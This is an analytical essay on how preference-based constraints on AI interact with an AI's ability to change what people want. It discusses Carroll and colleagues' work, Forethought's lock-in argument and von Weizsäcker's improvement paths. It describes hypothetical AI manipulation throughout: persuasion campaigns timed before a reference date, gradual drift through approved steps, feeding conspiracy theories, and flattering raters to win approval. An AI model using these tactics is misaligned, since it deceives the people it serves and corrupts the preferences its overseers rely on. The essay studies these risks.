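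Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. On average, they changed their answers to the repeated comparisons 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They changed their answers least often when nearly everything favoured one patient.

About half of the 404 participants gave fairly steady answers, and over the sessions they tended to base their choices on fewer of the patients' features. Keswani and colleagues point out that this could be learning. People often work out what they want as they choose, so they may start with a complicated rule and simplify it as they discover what matters to them. In that case, their later answers express their preferences better. But they may also have grown tired and stopped reading everything, and then their earlier answers would be the better guide. The less steady participants may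 not have formed a settled view yet, or may have thought afresh about each case because so much was at stake. The researchers conclude that one can't tell these explanations apart from a record of choices without also asking people for their reasons.

Under the fixed reading, a single survey can therefore turn a passing answer into a permanent rule. If the residents of the harbour town were as inconsistent as these participants, between 600 and 2,000 out of ten thousand would give something other than their usual answer on the day of the survey. That is a large error under a rule that gives each resident a veto. Surveying people several times before the reference date and recording their most common answer would reduce the error. But this method treats every change as noise, so it would also discard changes that came from learning.

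The record may also go out of date quickly. The researchers trained AI models on each participant's answers from one session and tested them on later sessions. For the 153 least steady participants, the models' errors grew significantly over time in three of four tests. The study covered only days, and Keswani and colleagues expect that larger changes might appear over longer periods. Its participants were laypeople whose choices affected no real patient.

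### The reluctant poet

Protecting fixed preferences can also make people miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* about a man called Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will hate it.

An AI that maximises initial reward gets Derek to become a poet and then endlessly encourages him to remain one, because that is what he originally wanted. Each step of this life scores −10 by the preferences he now has. The total is −1,000 after a hundred steps, and it can fall without limit because the AI ignores these scores. The paper adds that it is easy to construct examples in which the later person is as unhappy as one likes.

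A constraint on the fixed reading doesn't require an AI to make Derek a poet, but it permits the AI to do so if it has something to gain, for instance because its owner sells writing courses. Derek's later misery doesn't violate the constraint. Whether the AI may then help him give up poetry depends on the baseline. Under the inaction baseline, the AI compares his situation with one in which he never became a poet, so it may help him return to that situation. Under the stepwise baseline, it compares helping him with doing nothing at that step, which would leave him a poet. His original preferences rank giving up below carrying on, so the constraint forbids the AI to help.

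The example also counts against the idea that an AI will leave people's minds alone if it serves the preferences they started with, because the AI can give Derek the life he wanted only by making him stop wanting it. The researchers give a second example, which they admit is less plausible. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The AI can make him drink two by making him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three. This raises his score from −1 to 0 by his original preferences, but his score by his new ones is −5, because he worries more and still misses his target. An AI working for a company that sells bottled water could do this without violating a constraint that protects his original preferences.

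Regular updates would help Derek more than Bob. In an appendix, Carroll and colleagues consider an AI that makes a new plan at every step and scores it by the preferences the person has at that step. This AI would still push Derek into poetry, but would stop encouraging him once he hated it. It would keep feeding conspiracy theories to Bob, who, with his new preferences, approves of what the AI is doing to him.

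### Whether past desires have authority

Whether Derek has a complaint depends partly on whether a desire still matters once the person no longer has it. The philosopher Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), gave the example of a six-year-old who decides that he wants to celebrate his fiftieth birthday by riding a roller coaster. Hardly anyone would think that this gives the man of fifty a reason to ride one. But Brandt also described a convinced sceptic who for most of his life wants nobody to call a priest when he is dying, then weakens on his deathbed and asks for one. People disagree about which of the sceptic's wishes to follow. Brandt took such cases as evidence that satisfying desires is not a workable standard of welfare when desires change.

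R. M. Hare's *Moral Thinking* (1981) distinguishes what a person now wants for the present from what she now wants for later. His principle of prudence counts what people want at each time for that same time, and leaves out their present wishes about the future. On this view, the residents' preferences today can settle what should happen to the harbour today, but not in thirty years.

Parfit noticed that some desires are conditional on their own persistence. Someone who wants to go swimming this afternoon usually wants to go only if she still feels like it then. Other desires, such as the sceptic's wish to die without a priest, don't include this condition. A resident might want the harbour to survive because she enjoys walking there, or because she thinks the town owes it to the generations who built it. If she stops enjoying her walks, the first wish lapses, but the second still applies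 because it didn't depend on how she would later feel. Parfit also raised a problem for anyone who thinks that when a person has a desire makes no difference to how much it counts. They would have to give weight to all of a person's past desires, which few people are willing to do.

Carroll and colleagues compare the initial-reward objective to what Parfit called the present-aim theory, which holds that it is rational to act on one's present aims without giving special weight to future ones. This theory supports the fixed reading only on the day of the decision. Someone who follows it at fifty acts on the aims she has then, so the theory gives no authority to a record of her aims from thirty years earlier.

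Krister Bykvist, in *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), discusses a person who would wish to be single if he married and wish to be married if he stayed single. As Carroll and colleagues summarise his view, we should decide such questions by considering how each person we could become would judge the world they lived in, rather than from the standpoint of a single moment. Carroll and colleagues object that this means trusting the later person's judgement, which is risky if somebody has manipulated them.

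These philosophers disagree about what is good for a person or what she has reason to do. A designer could accept that old wishes have no authority of their own and still have the AI judge outcomes by them. The AI can't change what the residents originally wanted, just as a forger can't alter the old specimen that a bank compares a signature with. The reason for a change also seems to matter. Brandt's six-year-old changes his mind because he grows up. If a property developer had spent years talking him out of wanting to keep his family's house, his earlier wish would seem more relevant. The fixed reading gives both wishes the same weight because it ignores how a preference changed.

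### What happens before the reference date

A record of people's preferences reflects whatever has already shaped them. If the town fixes its reference time just after the campaign, the protected state is θ₁, in which the offices are worth 10 and the harbour 3. The constraint then allows the AI to build the offices at any time, even if the residents come to love their harbour again. Likewise, if people have adapted to hardship, the constraint will protect the low expectations they had on the day of the survey.

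On the fixed reading, the AI is therefore still rewarded for changing people's preferences, but only before the reference date. In the harbour town, a campaign before that date is still worth up to 30 to the AI, and may be worth more than it would be on the tracking reading. Most of the effect that Hackenburg and colleagues measured had faded within ten months, so on the tracking reading an AI might have to keep renewing it. On the fixed reading, the effect only has to last until the survey, because the constraint then protects the recorded preferences even after the campaign's effect on residents has faded.

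Anyone else with an interest in the result has the same incentive. The AI's owner could run the campaign before switching the AI on, and a rival could run one for the park. A designer can make this harder by choosing a reference date before anyone knew of the project, or by picking the date at random and announcing it afterwards. An earlier date is harder to interfere with, but the preferences will be more out of date and the evidence for them weaker. Someone has to infer those preferences from old surveys, votes and letters, and an AI that does this itself can choose an interpretation that suits it.

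The evidence of a person's preferences also has to come from before the AI's first action. An online essay, *Heroin model*, describes an AI that can either force heroin on a person or leave them alone, after which the person's actions reveal their preferences. They desperately seek more heroin if the AI forces it on them, and make a moderate effort to avoid it otherwise. A constraint that protects the preferences this person had yesterday could still fail if it lets the AI use today's behaviour as evidence of what they wanted then.

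### New situations and new people

The residents' original preferences rank the four outcomes they knew about. Suppose that, twenty years later, someone invents a floating power station that would fill the harbour and supply the whole region with electricity. Nobody had a view about it at the reference time, so nobody ranked it below the baseline, and the ranking test as worded would permit it. The designer could instead require evidence that people would have found the new outcome at least as good as the baseline, but there can be no direct evidence of their views on something they had never heard of. The AI would then have to refuse almost every invention.

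Someone could try to predict what the residents would have thought if they had known about the power station. But the residents' view might have depended on what they heard about it first. Whoever makes the prediction has to decide what to tell these imaginary residents, so an AI making the prediction gets a new opportunity to influence the result.

People who arrive after the reference date have no recorded preferences. If the constraint ignores them, it protects fewer of the town's inhabitants every year, and after a century it protects nobody alive. If it keeps counting the preferences of the dead, those preferences can block a power station that would affect only the living. The designer could also give each newcomer their own reference date, such as their eighteenth birthday, but an AI that runs the schools or makes children's films would then have up to eighteen years to shape their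 preferences.

### Preserving preferences for a very long time

Human institutions have always struggled to carry out their founders' wishes for long, because they depend on successors with wishes of their own. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that this could change with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do everything at least as well and as cheaply as any human.

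Computers can detect and correct copying errors, so an institution could keep a detailed statement of its values for millions or even billions of years with very little risk of corruption. If it kept copies in many places, no local accident could destroy them all. It could also store a mind that holds those values, either a digital copy of a human brain or an artificial mind built for the purpose, and consult it about situations the founders had not foreseen. In the harbour town, the AI could ask simulated residents from the reference year about the floating power station.

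The AI systems that carry out the values might still change as they learn. Forethought suggests several ways to prevent this:

- The institution can restart a system in its original state whenever a hard question comes up, and tell it only what it needs to know to answer.
- It can start several copies, inform each of them differently, and have them discuss the question.
- It can return systems that do routine work to a well-tested state at frequent intervals.
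- It can put a decision to many systems with slightly different backgrounds and take a majority vote, which cancels out random changes.

If some line of thought might still lead the systems to doubt the original values, a sufficiently cautious institution could keep them from encountering it. In the extreme, it could halt philosophical or even technological progress so that no question arose that the original values couldn't answer. Forethought thinks it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal source of change it chose. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and allowed it to defend itself, it could pursue its aims for at least millions of years.

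These claims are about what would be feasible, and Forethought says little about how likely anyone is to do it. They also assume that people learn how to give an AI the goals they intend, which Forethought describes as an unsolved problem. Still, the argument makes lock-in a more serious objection to the fixed reading. When people enforce an outdated rule, they eventually reinterpret it or stop enforcing it. The AI systems Forethought describes would do neither, so the town could still be without its park long after everyone had forgotten the reason.

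The same stability could preserve things people value. Forethought notes that humane values and liberal democracy may need some stability to survive in the long run. An institution can also be stable against everything except the decisions of certain people. The town could fix θ₀ as the standard and let residents replace it only by a formal vote. This would give residents a way to get their park, but it would also give the AI a reason to influence the vote.

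### The case for fixing preferences anyway

The main argument for the fixed reading is that influence after the reference date can't affect what the constraint permits, however persuasive the AI becomes. On the tracking reading, any later conversation, news report or closed ferry route might turn a forbidden outcome into a permitted one. Rules that require both earlier and later approval also prevent this, but only because they too depend on the earlier preferences.

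The argument becomes stronger as AI systems get better at influencing people. If an AI has little influence over what residents want, their approval of the offices in ten years' time is good evidence that the offices suit them. But if the AI could have produced that approval whether or not the offices suited them, the approval is almost no evidence that they do. An old record of the residents' preferences may then be the better guide, even though it is dated and contains errors.

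Fixing preferences also lets people bind themselves, as Alice wanted to when she asked her assistant to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food. A fixed record makes the AI easier to supervise, because outsiders can inspect the record before the AI acts and check each plan against it without having to work out whether the AI has influenced people's latest opinions.

A defender can also argue that when the fixed reading goes wrong, it usually makes the AI refuse something. The residents who want a park still have their harbour, and they can have the park later if someone lifts the constraint. When the tracking reading goes wrong, the AI may demolish the harbour before anybody notices. Derek's case is an exception, because the fixed reading permits the AI to make a person's life worse. The defence also assumes that someone can lift the constraint and that the AI can't manipulate them into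 lifting it.

How long the constraint has to last therefore matters a great deal. In a two-year waterfront project, a careful record of what residents wanted before the AI arrived has little time to go out of date, and the harbour would be hard to restore after a mistake. An AI that managed the town for a century would spend most of that time applying the preferences of people who had died or changed their minds.

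## Following preferences as they change

If θₜ is people's preference state at the moment of judgement, an outcome x passes the ranking test on the tracking reading when

u(x, θₜ) ≥ u(b, θₜ)

If the constraint follows preferences as they change, the AI may build the park once the residents have come to prefer it to the harbour. Both the AI and the residents then do better than they would if the constraint were fixed to the residents' earlier preferences.

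New inventions and new people also cause less trouble than they do under the fixed reading. Residents can look at the plans for a floating power station and rank it themselves. The constraint protects whoever lives in the town now. Derek, the reluctant poet, can have his AI help him give up a life that only his earlier self wanted.

The AI also doesn't have to ask why people want what they want. *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (von Weizsäcker, 2013) compares preferences in a free society to votes in a secret ballot. A vote counts regardless of why the voter cast it, and an official who examined her reasons before counting it would not be respecting her choice. But if the AI ignores the causes of preferences, it also ignores its own influence on them.

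### Real-time and final reward

Carroll and colleagues examine two objectives that follow a person's preferences as they change. They define the real-time reward objective as

U = Σ R_θt(s_t, a_t, s_t₊₁), summed over the steps t = 0, 1, …, N − 1

Evaluating each step by the preferences the person has at that step is appealing because the person living through a moment seems the right one to judge it. Recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks over time do something similar, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

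The final-reward objective instead judges every step by the preferences the person ends up with:

U = Σ R_θN(s_t, a_t, s_t₊₁), summed over the same steps

Following preferences as they change is appealing because people often understand what they want better in hindsight. Developers come close to this objective when they train a language model on people's comparisons of finished responses. The model can then score well by winning raters over before they rate, through flattery or by hiding information.

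The two objectives give different results for Bob and the conspiracy theories. Suppose Bob starts in his natural state, so the first step of showing him conspiracy theories scores −100. That step turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one scores +100. If leaving him alone in his natural state scores 0, the real-time total after n steps of conspiracy theories is

−100 + 100(n − 1) = 100(n − 2)

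The total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three. An AI that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one. Final reward is worse because it scores the first step by Bob's later preferences too. The total is then 100n, so influencing him is the best plan even for an AI that plans only one step ahead.

Carroll and colleagues describe a similar outcome for Alice, who wanted help eating healthily. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction could learn that easing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice would end up truly satisfied, although her earlier self would have been horrified.

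On the tracking reading, a constraint can be stricter than either real-time reward or final reward, depending on when the AI applies it. Under real-time reward, Bob's later enthusiasm can outweigh his first objection. If the AI has to satisfy the constraint before every action, it can't show Bob the first conspiracy theory, because at that point he would rather be left alone. But if the AI has to satisfy the constraint only at the end, Bob's first objection has no effect, just as under final reward.

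Testing before every action still permits any influence that the person doesn't object to at the time, such as the campaign for the offices. The test can also forbid influence that people would later be grateful for. Carroll and colleagues point out that if you change the story in an example like Bob's but keep the mathematics, the influence may seem desirable. For example, a child might hate her first piano lesson and love all the later ones. A test that uses only the numbers can't distinguish the piano lessons from the conspiracy theories.

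### Why long horizons make influence pay

The conspiracy example suggests that influence becomes more attractive the further ahead an AI plans. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple class of cases. The person has two possible states, θ_A at the start and θ_B after a particular action by the AI. Nothing happens by chance, and once the person is in θ_B there is no way back. Let r̄ be the average real-time reward per step in the long run:

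r̄(π, s, θ) = the limit, as h grows without bound, of (1/h) × (total real-time reward over h steps)

Here the AI follows policy π, starting with the world in state s and the person in state θ. Let s₀ be the state of the world at the start and s′ its state just after the influence. The theorem concerns cases in which some policy π satisfies

r̄(π, s′, θ_B) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ_A) > ε

where the maximum covers all policies π₀ that never change the person, and ε is a positive margin. If the AI then maximises real-time reward over a long enough horizon, every optimal policy changes the person.

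In words, influence eventually becomes optimal if the AI can get a higher average score from the changed person than from the unchanged one. If influencing the person lowers the score by K once and then raises it by g at every later step, the total gain exceeds the loss after about K/g steps. The theorem doesn't quite cover Bob, because he recovers when the AI leaves him alone, but the same reasoning applies to him.

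The same applies to a constrained AI that pursues its own gain. Suppose the gains in the harbour town arrive over ten years, with the offices bringing in 5 a year and the moved harbour 2 a year. A campaign that costs 5 is a bad investment for an AI that looks one year ahead, because the offices would net 5 − 5 = 0, less than the harbour's 2. It is a good investment for an AI that looks two years ahead, because the offices would net 10 − 5 = 5, more than the harbour's 4.

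Shortening the horizon rules out influence that takes longer than the horizon, and it makes slowly rewarded influence less worthwhile. But some influence is rewarded immediately, and a short horizon can hide its later drawbacks. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a recommender system that can show a user clickbait, which scores well immediately but leaves the user disillusioned with later recommendations. A system that looks one step ahead always chooses clickbait, while one that plans further ahead doesn't. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

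A short horizon also makes an AI less capable. An AI that planned only a week ahead would have little reason to run a two-year campaign, but it couldn't rebuild a waterfront either.

### Improvement paths

Even if the AI has to pass the test before every action, it can still move people's preferences far from where they started by making each change acceptable at the time. This raises the question of whether people can trust a chain of changes when they approve each one. Von Weizsäcker has worked on a version of this question since 1971. Economists judge an economy by how well it satisfies people's preferences. If the economy also shapes those preferences, von Weizsäcker says, the economist is using a measuring rod whose length changes with the table it measures.

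Someone who lives with A may prefer A to B, yet prefer B once she has lived with B. Von Weizsäcker asks whether she could get from A to B through a series of changes, each of which she would prefer at the time, and whether she could return the same way. If she can get there but not back, he considers B better in a sense. He doesn't try to decide which of her two rankings is correct.

Write θ(x) for the preference state of people who are used to outcome x. An improvement path is a series of outcomes x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, in which people who are used to one outcome prefer the next:

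u(x_k₊₁, θ(x_k)) > u(x_k, θ(x_k))

Preferences are adaptive in von Weizsäcker's sense if people who move to something they prefer still prefer it once they are used to it. For any two outcomes x and y:

if u(y, θ(x)) > u(x, θ(x)), then u(y, θ(y)) > u(x, θ(y))

The same has to hold with ≥ in place of >. In his example, someone who lives in Berlin would rather live in Paris, and still prefers Paris after moving there. Unlike Elster's sense of the word, the definition doesn't require a restricted set of options. It includes preferences that never change as a special case.

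Von Weizsäcker proves that if preferences are adaptive in this sense and meet some further conditions, no improvement path leads back to its start. He also proves a converse, which assumes that no improvement path leads back to its start and that what people end up buying at given prices doesn't depend on their initial tastes. Preferences are then adaptive in this sense, and there is a fixed function V such that an improvement path leads from x to y exactly when V(y) > V(x). Von Weizsäcker (2014), in *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability*, concludes that improvement paths can then be used to judge people's welfare even though their preferences change.

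This would help the tracking reading. If V exists, an AI that moves people only along improvement paths can never bring them to an outcome with a lower V. V stays the same as their preferences change, so it serves as a fixed standard, and no one has to record preferences at a reference time.

The general proof is long, but von Weizsäcker gives a short one for a special case. It assumes that satisfaction is comparable across preference states, and that people value each outcome most when they are used to it. Along an improvement path,

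u(x₀, θ(x₀)) < u(x₁, θ(x₀)) ≤ u(x₁, θ(x₁)) < u(x₂, θ(x₁)) ≤ …

Each < holds because people prefer the next step, and each ≤ holds because they value an outcome more once they are used to it. Satisfaction therefore keeps rising, so the path can't return to its start. In this special case, the end of the path also passes the level test against the original outcome.

The general theorem doesn't need a common scale, but it has other conditions. Preferences must be continuous, so that a slight change in an outcome never reverses a strict preference, and people must always prefer to have more of every good. There are also technical conditions on how rankings differ between preference states. Von Weizsäcker shows with three separate outcomes that the definition alone isn't enough:

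| People used to | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A | C |
| B | C | B | A |
| C | A | C | B |

These preferences are adaptive in von Weizsäcker's sense. For example, people who are used to A prefer B, and they still prefer B to A once they are used to B. Yet they will move from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A, approving of each move.

In *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (2005), von Weizsäcker notes that his proof depends on continuity and that he can't simply extend the theorem to goods that come only in whole units. This matters for an AI that offers people a few distinct plans, such as a harbour, offices or a park. If the harbour town has four options and nothing in between, the theorem doesn't rule out a circle.

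### People who always want something else

Von Weizsäcker calls the opposite pattern "anti-adaptive". A person with this pattern values a thing less because she has it, so she treats change as an advantage in itself. Elster's example of London and Paris fits the pattern. An AI could move such a person from London to Paris, wait until she misses London, and move her back. She would approve both moves and end up where she started. If the AI's owner ran a removal firm, the firm could profit from repeating the moves for as long as she could pay.

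Von Weizsäcker argues that most people aren't like this, and that human behaviour would be far less predictable if they were. He also cites research on habit, which finds that people tend to want more of what they have consumed before. But a constraint that protects everyone also has to protect restless people. If a town has a few hundred of them, the AI can find them and offer them changes that they will approve and later regret.

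### Gradual drift

Even without circles, a chain of approved steps can take people somewhere they would have refused to go directly. Suppose the AI can turn the waterfront from a working harbour into a promenade in three stages. Position 0 is the harbour as it is, and position 3 is a promenade with no boats. Each position is worth 1 more to the residents than the one before, but they resist any move away from what they are used to, and this resistance equals half the squared distance. If they are used to position x, they therefore value position y at

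y − ½(y − x)²

| Residents used to | Value of 0 | Value of 1 | Value of 2 | Value of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Position 1 | −0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Position 2 | −2 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Position 3 | −4.5 | −1 | 1.5 | 3 |

If the AI proposes to go straight from 0 to 3, the residents refuse, because they would gain 3 against a resistance of 4.5. But they accept a move from 0 to 1, which gains 1 against a resistance of 0.5. Once they are used to 1, they accept 2 on the same terms, and later 3. By then they would strongly oppose bringing the harbour back.

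The AI has to give the residents time to get used to each position. If it proposes moving from position 1 to position 2 while they are still used to position 0, they refuse, because they value position 1 at 0.5 and position 2 at 0. Having to pass the test before each step therefore slows the AI down, but if it waits for the residents to adjust each time, it can reach position 3 without their ever objecting.

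Small steps can overcome even strong resistance. Suppose the residents resisted ten times as much, making the resistance five times the squared distance. They would refuse a whole step, which would gain them 1 against a resistance of 5. But they would accept a tenth of a step, which gains 0.1 against a resistance of 0.05, and thirty such steps lead to position 3.

This works because squaring the distance makes resistance to small changes disproportionately small. If resistance were 1.5 times the distance instead, the residents would refuse steps of any size. An AI can therefore lead people along in this way only if they mind ten small changes less than one large change of the same total size.

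### Progress or breach

Von Weizsäcker would count the promenade as progress. He assumes that people prefer an improvement path to staying with the outcome and preferences it starts from, even though they know their preferences will change along the way. This assumption, which he calls the Improvement Axiom, applies only if they expect that the path won't bring them back to where they began. The residents of the harbour town would then refuse the promenade but agree to a series of steps that ends in it.

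This combination can make sense. If the residents resist because sudden change is disruptive, taking three steps helps by cutting their total resistance from 4.5 to 1.5. A fisherman has time to find new work, and a family that swims off the quay has time to find another beach. But the residents may instead resist because they believe their town ought to have a working harbour. Going slowly doesn't answer that belief and only gives them time to abandon it. The starting value of −1.5 could reflect either reason, so the ranking test can't distinguish a considerate plan from one that wears people down.

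The AI could ask residents whether they would accept the promenade if it came gradually. This would help to distinguish residents who fear disruption, who could say yes, from those who care about the harbour itself, who could say no. The AI would have to ask before the first step, because by later stages the residents' preferences would already have changed.

Vanberg criticizes von Weizsäcker's approach in *Adaptive preferences, normative individualism, and individual liberty* (Vanberg, 2014). He allows that people often value what they have chosen before, but doubts the Improvement Axiom. The axiom seems plausible for someone who learns to enjoy playing the piano, but much less plausible for alcohol or tobacco. A smoker may prefer each cigarette to going without, but few non-smokers would start if they knew they would become heavy smokers.

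Vanberg also warns that V could justify coercion. If V ranks the promenade above the harbour, an adviser could conclude that residents who refuse the direct move are mistaken about their own interests, and recommend forcing it on them as a parent makes a child practise the piano. Similarly, an AI could demolish the harbour at once and claim that the residents would have agreed to every step if it had gone slowly.

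This objection rests on a distinction drawn by the economist Viktor Vanberg. Utility individualism judges policies by how well they serve people's true interests, while choice individualism requires that people themselves be allowed to choose. A choice individualist doesn't need a function V to settle whether the harbour or the promenade is really better, and doesn't need people's preferences to be adaptive in von Weizsäcker's sense. If the residents refuse the promenade today, the AI may not build it today, and if they accept a first step, it may take that step. Choice individualism would therefore permit the drift but not the jump if it were applied at every stage.

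Von Weizsäcker gives a reason to worry about giving refusals too much weight: people who value whatever they are used to will vote against most changes, including many they would later be glad of. He thinks a market economy avoids this problem because entrepreneurs can launch products that most people would have rejected beforehand but come to approve of afterwards. In *The Normative Co-evolution of the Market Economy and Democracy*, von Weizsäcker (2017) adds that a unanimity rule would lead to stagnation, because anyone opposed to a change could veto it. A preference-level constraint gives everyone that kind of veto.

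But an entrepreneur usually adds an option and leaves the old ones in place for a while. People who dislike a new phone can keep their old one, so those who switch show that they prefer the new one. When an AI removes the only harbour, the residents can't go back, so their later contentment is weaker evidence that they benefited.

### A baseline that moves with each step

The baseline can move with the residents' preferences, as the stepwise inaction baseline does. Comparing every step with the original harbour instead would not stop the drift. When the residents are used to position 2, they value position 3 at 2.5 and the original harbour at −2, so the last step passes by a wider margin than when it is compared with position 2.

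Holding the preferences fixed would stop it. Residents who are used to position 0 value positions 0 to 3 at 0, 0.5, 0 and −1.5. With the original harbour as the baseline, the AI could go no further than position 2, which they value as much as the original harbour. With a moving baseline, it could go only to position 1, because they value position 2 less than position 1.

The choice of baseline matters more for people who tire of what they have. Suppose each position is now worth 1 less than the one before, but residents add 1.5 to the value of any position they aren't used to. If they are used to position 0, they value it at 0 and position 1 at −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, so they accept the move. Once they are used to position 1, they value it at −1 and position 2 at −2 + 1.5 = −0.5, so they accept again, and later accept position 3 for the same reason. With a moving baseline, the AI can move them through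 every position, although each is worse than the last.

If the baseline stays at position 0, the AI has to compare position 2 with position 0. Residents who are used to position 1 value position 0 at 1.5, because they now miss it, and position 2 at −0.5, so the constraint forbids the second step. If the AI has to keep passing the test once the residents are used to position 1, it can't take the first step either.

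A moving baseline can also let losses build up when nobody's preferences change. Suppose a resident can't rank a park against either the existing harbour or a harbour with half the moorings, although she clearly prefers the full harbour to the half-size one. She doesn't prefer the harbour to the park, so the AI may replace the harbour with the park. She doesn't prefer the park to the half-size harbour either, so the AI may then replace the park with the half-size harbour. She ends up with something clearly worse than she started with, although neither step violated the constraint. Comparing the half-size harbour with the original would have revealed the loss. Von Weizsäcker's theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that people in any given state can rank all the outcomes.

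Measuring against a fixed baseline may still attribute changes to the AI that it didn't cause, but it shows a series of small losses as one large loss.

### When an AI persuades directly

Von Weizsäcker's theorem assumes that a person's preferences change only in response to what that person has consumed. Under this assumption, someone who has lived with a promenade for long enough has the preferences that promenades produce, regardless of who built it or what anyone said about it, so θ depends only on x. An AI that talks to people violates this assumption, because it can make them want offices while they still live beside a harbour.

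Once the link breaks, an AI can lead even people with ordinary habits in a circle. In the harbour town, it runs its campaign and builds the offices with the residents' approval. It then runs a second campaign that restores their original preferences, and it rebuilds the harbour. The residents have approved both projects and are back where they began. An AI whose owner earned a fee for each project could do this repeatedly. No function V can exist here, because it would have to rank the offices above the harbour and the harbour above the offices.

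In 2005 von Weizsäcker sketched an extension of his theory to cover the influence other people have on preferences. In 2017 he argued that a society can have a coherent idea of progress if people influence one another mainly through imitation, which he treats as similar to habit. People who copy their neighbours tend to value what is already common around them, just as habit leads people to value what they already have.

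Von Weizsäcker developed these ideas further in a book, *Freedom and Adaptive Preferences* (2024), which is free to read online. One of its six parts covers influence between people and includes a chapter on imitation and advertising. He argues there that allowing advertising in most cases is compatible with a workable system of individual freedoms.

An AI could influence most of the town through imitation by persuading only a few admired residents to move their businesses into offices and letting the others copy them. The others would be imitating their neighbours, but the AI would have chosen which neighbours they imitated.

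In his 2017 argument, von Weizsäcker considers influence on other people's preferences legitimate only if those who exert it compete with one another. In a democracy with a free press, a resident who hears the case for offices from a developer can also hear the case for the harbour from the fishermen. Competition doesn't guarantee that she will reach the right view, but it prevents any single party from controlling what she comes to want. If one AI runs the planning office, writes the local news and answers the residents' questions, it has no competitors. Several AI systems might provide some competition if their owners wanted different things from the waterfront, but not if all the owners would profit from the offices.

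## Rules that combine earlier and later preferences

The fixed reading stops the campaign for the offices but also blocks the park, while the tracking reading allows the park and lets the campaign work. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several rules that might stop the campaign and still allow the park. Some use more than one set of preferences, and others depend on how people's preferences changed.

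### Approval at both dates

Governments face a similar problem when they "nudge" people, or present a choice so that people are more likely to pick one option, without removing the others. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the people it affects would judge afterwards, with full information and time to reflect, that it left them better off. The philosopher L. A. Paul and Sunstein later objected that some choices change what a person values. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, illustrates the objection with a government that nudges someone who prefers a child-free life into adopting a child. The new parent loves the child and is glad of the nudge, so the nudge passes Thaler and Sunstein's test.

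The natural repair is to require approval beforehand as well. Under a preference-level constraint, an outcome x would then have to pass the ranking test in the residents' state at the reference time and in their present state:

u(x, θ₀) ≥ u(b, θ₀) and u(x, θₜ) ≥ u(b, θₜ)

This makes the campaign useless, because the offices then pass the second condition but still fail the first, by 4 to 10. The second condition can only remove outcomes that θ₀ would have permitted, so the AI cannot gain from any change in people's preferences. But the park also fails the first condition by 4 to 10, even when the residents have come to prefer it without prompting.

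The two-date rule therefore does no better than the fixed reading for the harbour town, but it does do better for Derek, the reluctant poet. If the baseline is a life in which the AI never interfered, the rule forbids an AI to push him into poetry, because once he had become a poet, Derek would rather have had the life without interference.

The rule also gives the AI a reason to stop people from changing their minds. Suppose the residents might come to value the moved harbour less than the existing one. This would make no difference to the AI under the fixed reading, but under the two-date rule the AI would lose its gain of 20. It would therefore give up anything up to 20 to keep their opinion as it is.

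Pettigrew shows that requiring approval at both dates can also permit too much. In a case he calls Unhappy Parent, someone values parenthood at 128 and a child-free life at 120. After adopting, they would value parenthood at only 12 and a child-free life at 8. They want to adopt beforehand and are glad of it afterwards, so adoption passes the ranking test at both dates. Yet they end up with a life they value at 12, when they could have had one they valued at 120. Pettigrew thinks they would do better to stay child-free and live with a slight regret. Adoption would fail the level test, but only if their values before and after adopting can be measured on a common scale.

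### Approval by every state people could reach

Carroll and colleagues' standard of unambiguous desirability extends the requirement of approval to every preference state a person could come to have. A policy π meets the standard if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ

Here EU_θ(π) is the expected total reward of the policy π when θ scores every step, π_noop is the policy of doing nothing, and Θ contains every state the person could reach under some policy of the AI. The standard allows some influence because Carroll and colleagues want to leave room for systems whose purpose is to change people, such as educational assistants and therapy chatbots.

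Doing nothing always meets the standard, so Carroll and colleagues add a second step, which they call ParetoUD. The AI must choose an unambiguously desirable policy that no other such policy improves on. One policy improves on another if it is at least as good under every θ and better under at least one. A constrained AI doesn't need this step, because it already uses its own goal to choose among the permitted policies.

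In the harbour town, the offices fail under θ₀ and under θ₂, where the residents value them at 1 and the harbour at 2. The park passes under θ₁ and θ₂ but fails under θ₀. The rule therefore stops the campaign and blocks the park, leaving only the existing harbour and the moved one, which the residents value equally in all three states.

Even moving the harbour passes only because the example has so few states. If some argument could convince the residents that the old quay is sacred, the residents in that state would also have a veto, and the AI would have to leave the waterfront alone even if nobody ever made the argument to them. Similarly, Bob in his natural state would rather see no conspiracy theories, so any policy that shows him one fails, and only inaction passes, although Bob the conspiracy theorist would rank it last.

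Carroll and colleagues accept that their standard is conservative, and suggest that if only inaction passes, developers should ask whether to build the system at all. Kanwal and Tran object that a rule that recommends inaction so often is of little use without an account of which preference changes are improvements. This objection is too harsh when the possible states mostly agree, because ParetoUD then recommends something better than inaction.

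But the objection becomes stronger as AI systems become more persuasive. Since Θ contains every state the AI could bring about, an AI that is better at influencing people faces more vetoes, including some from states that only a drug or a cult could produce. A designer could leave those states out, but would then be deciding which preferences are legitimate, which Carroll and colleagues designed the standard to avoid. An AI might also remove a veto by making the state that produces it unreachable, for instance by ensuring that nobody in the town ever hears the argument about the sacred quay.

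### The preferences people would have had without the AI

A designer could instead judge outcomes by the preferences people would have had if the AI had done nothing. Carroll and colleagues apply this idea to goals in their "natural shifts reward", which weights each θ at each step by the probability that the person would have been in that state without the AI's influence.

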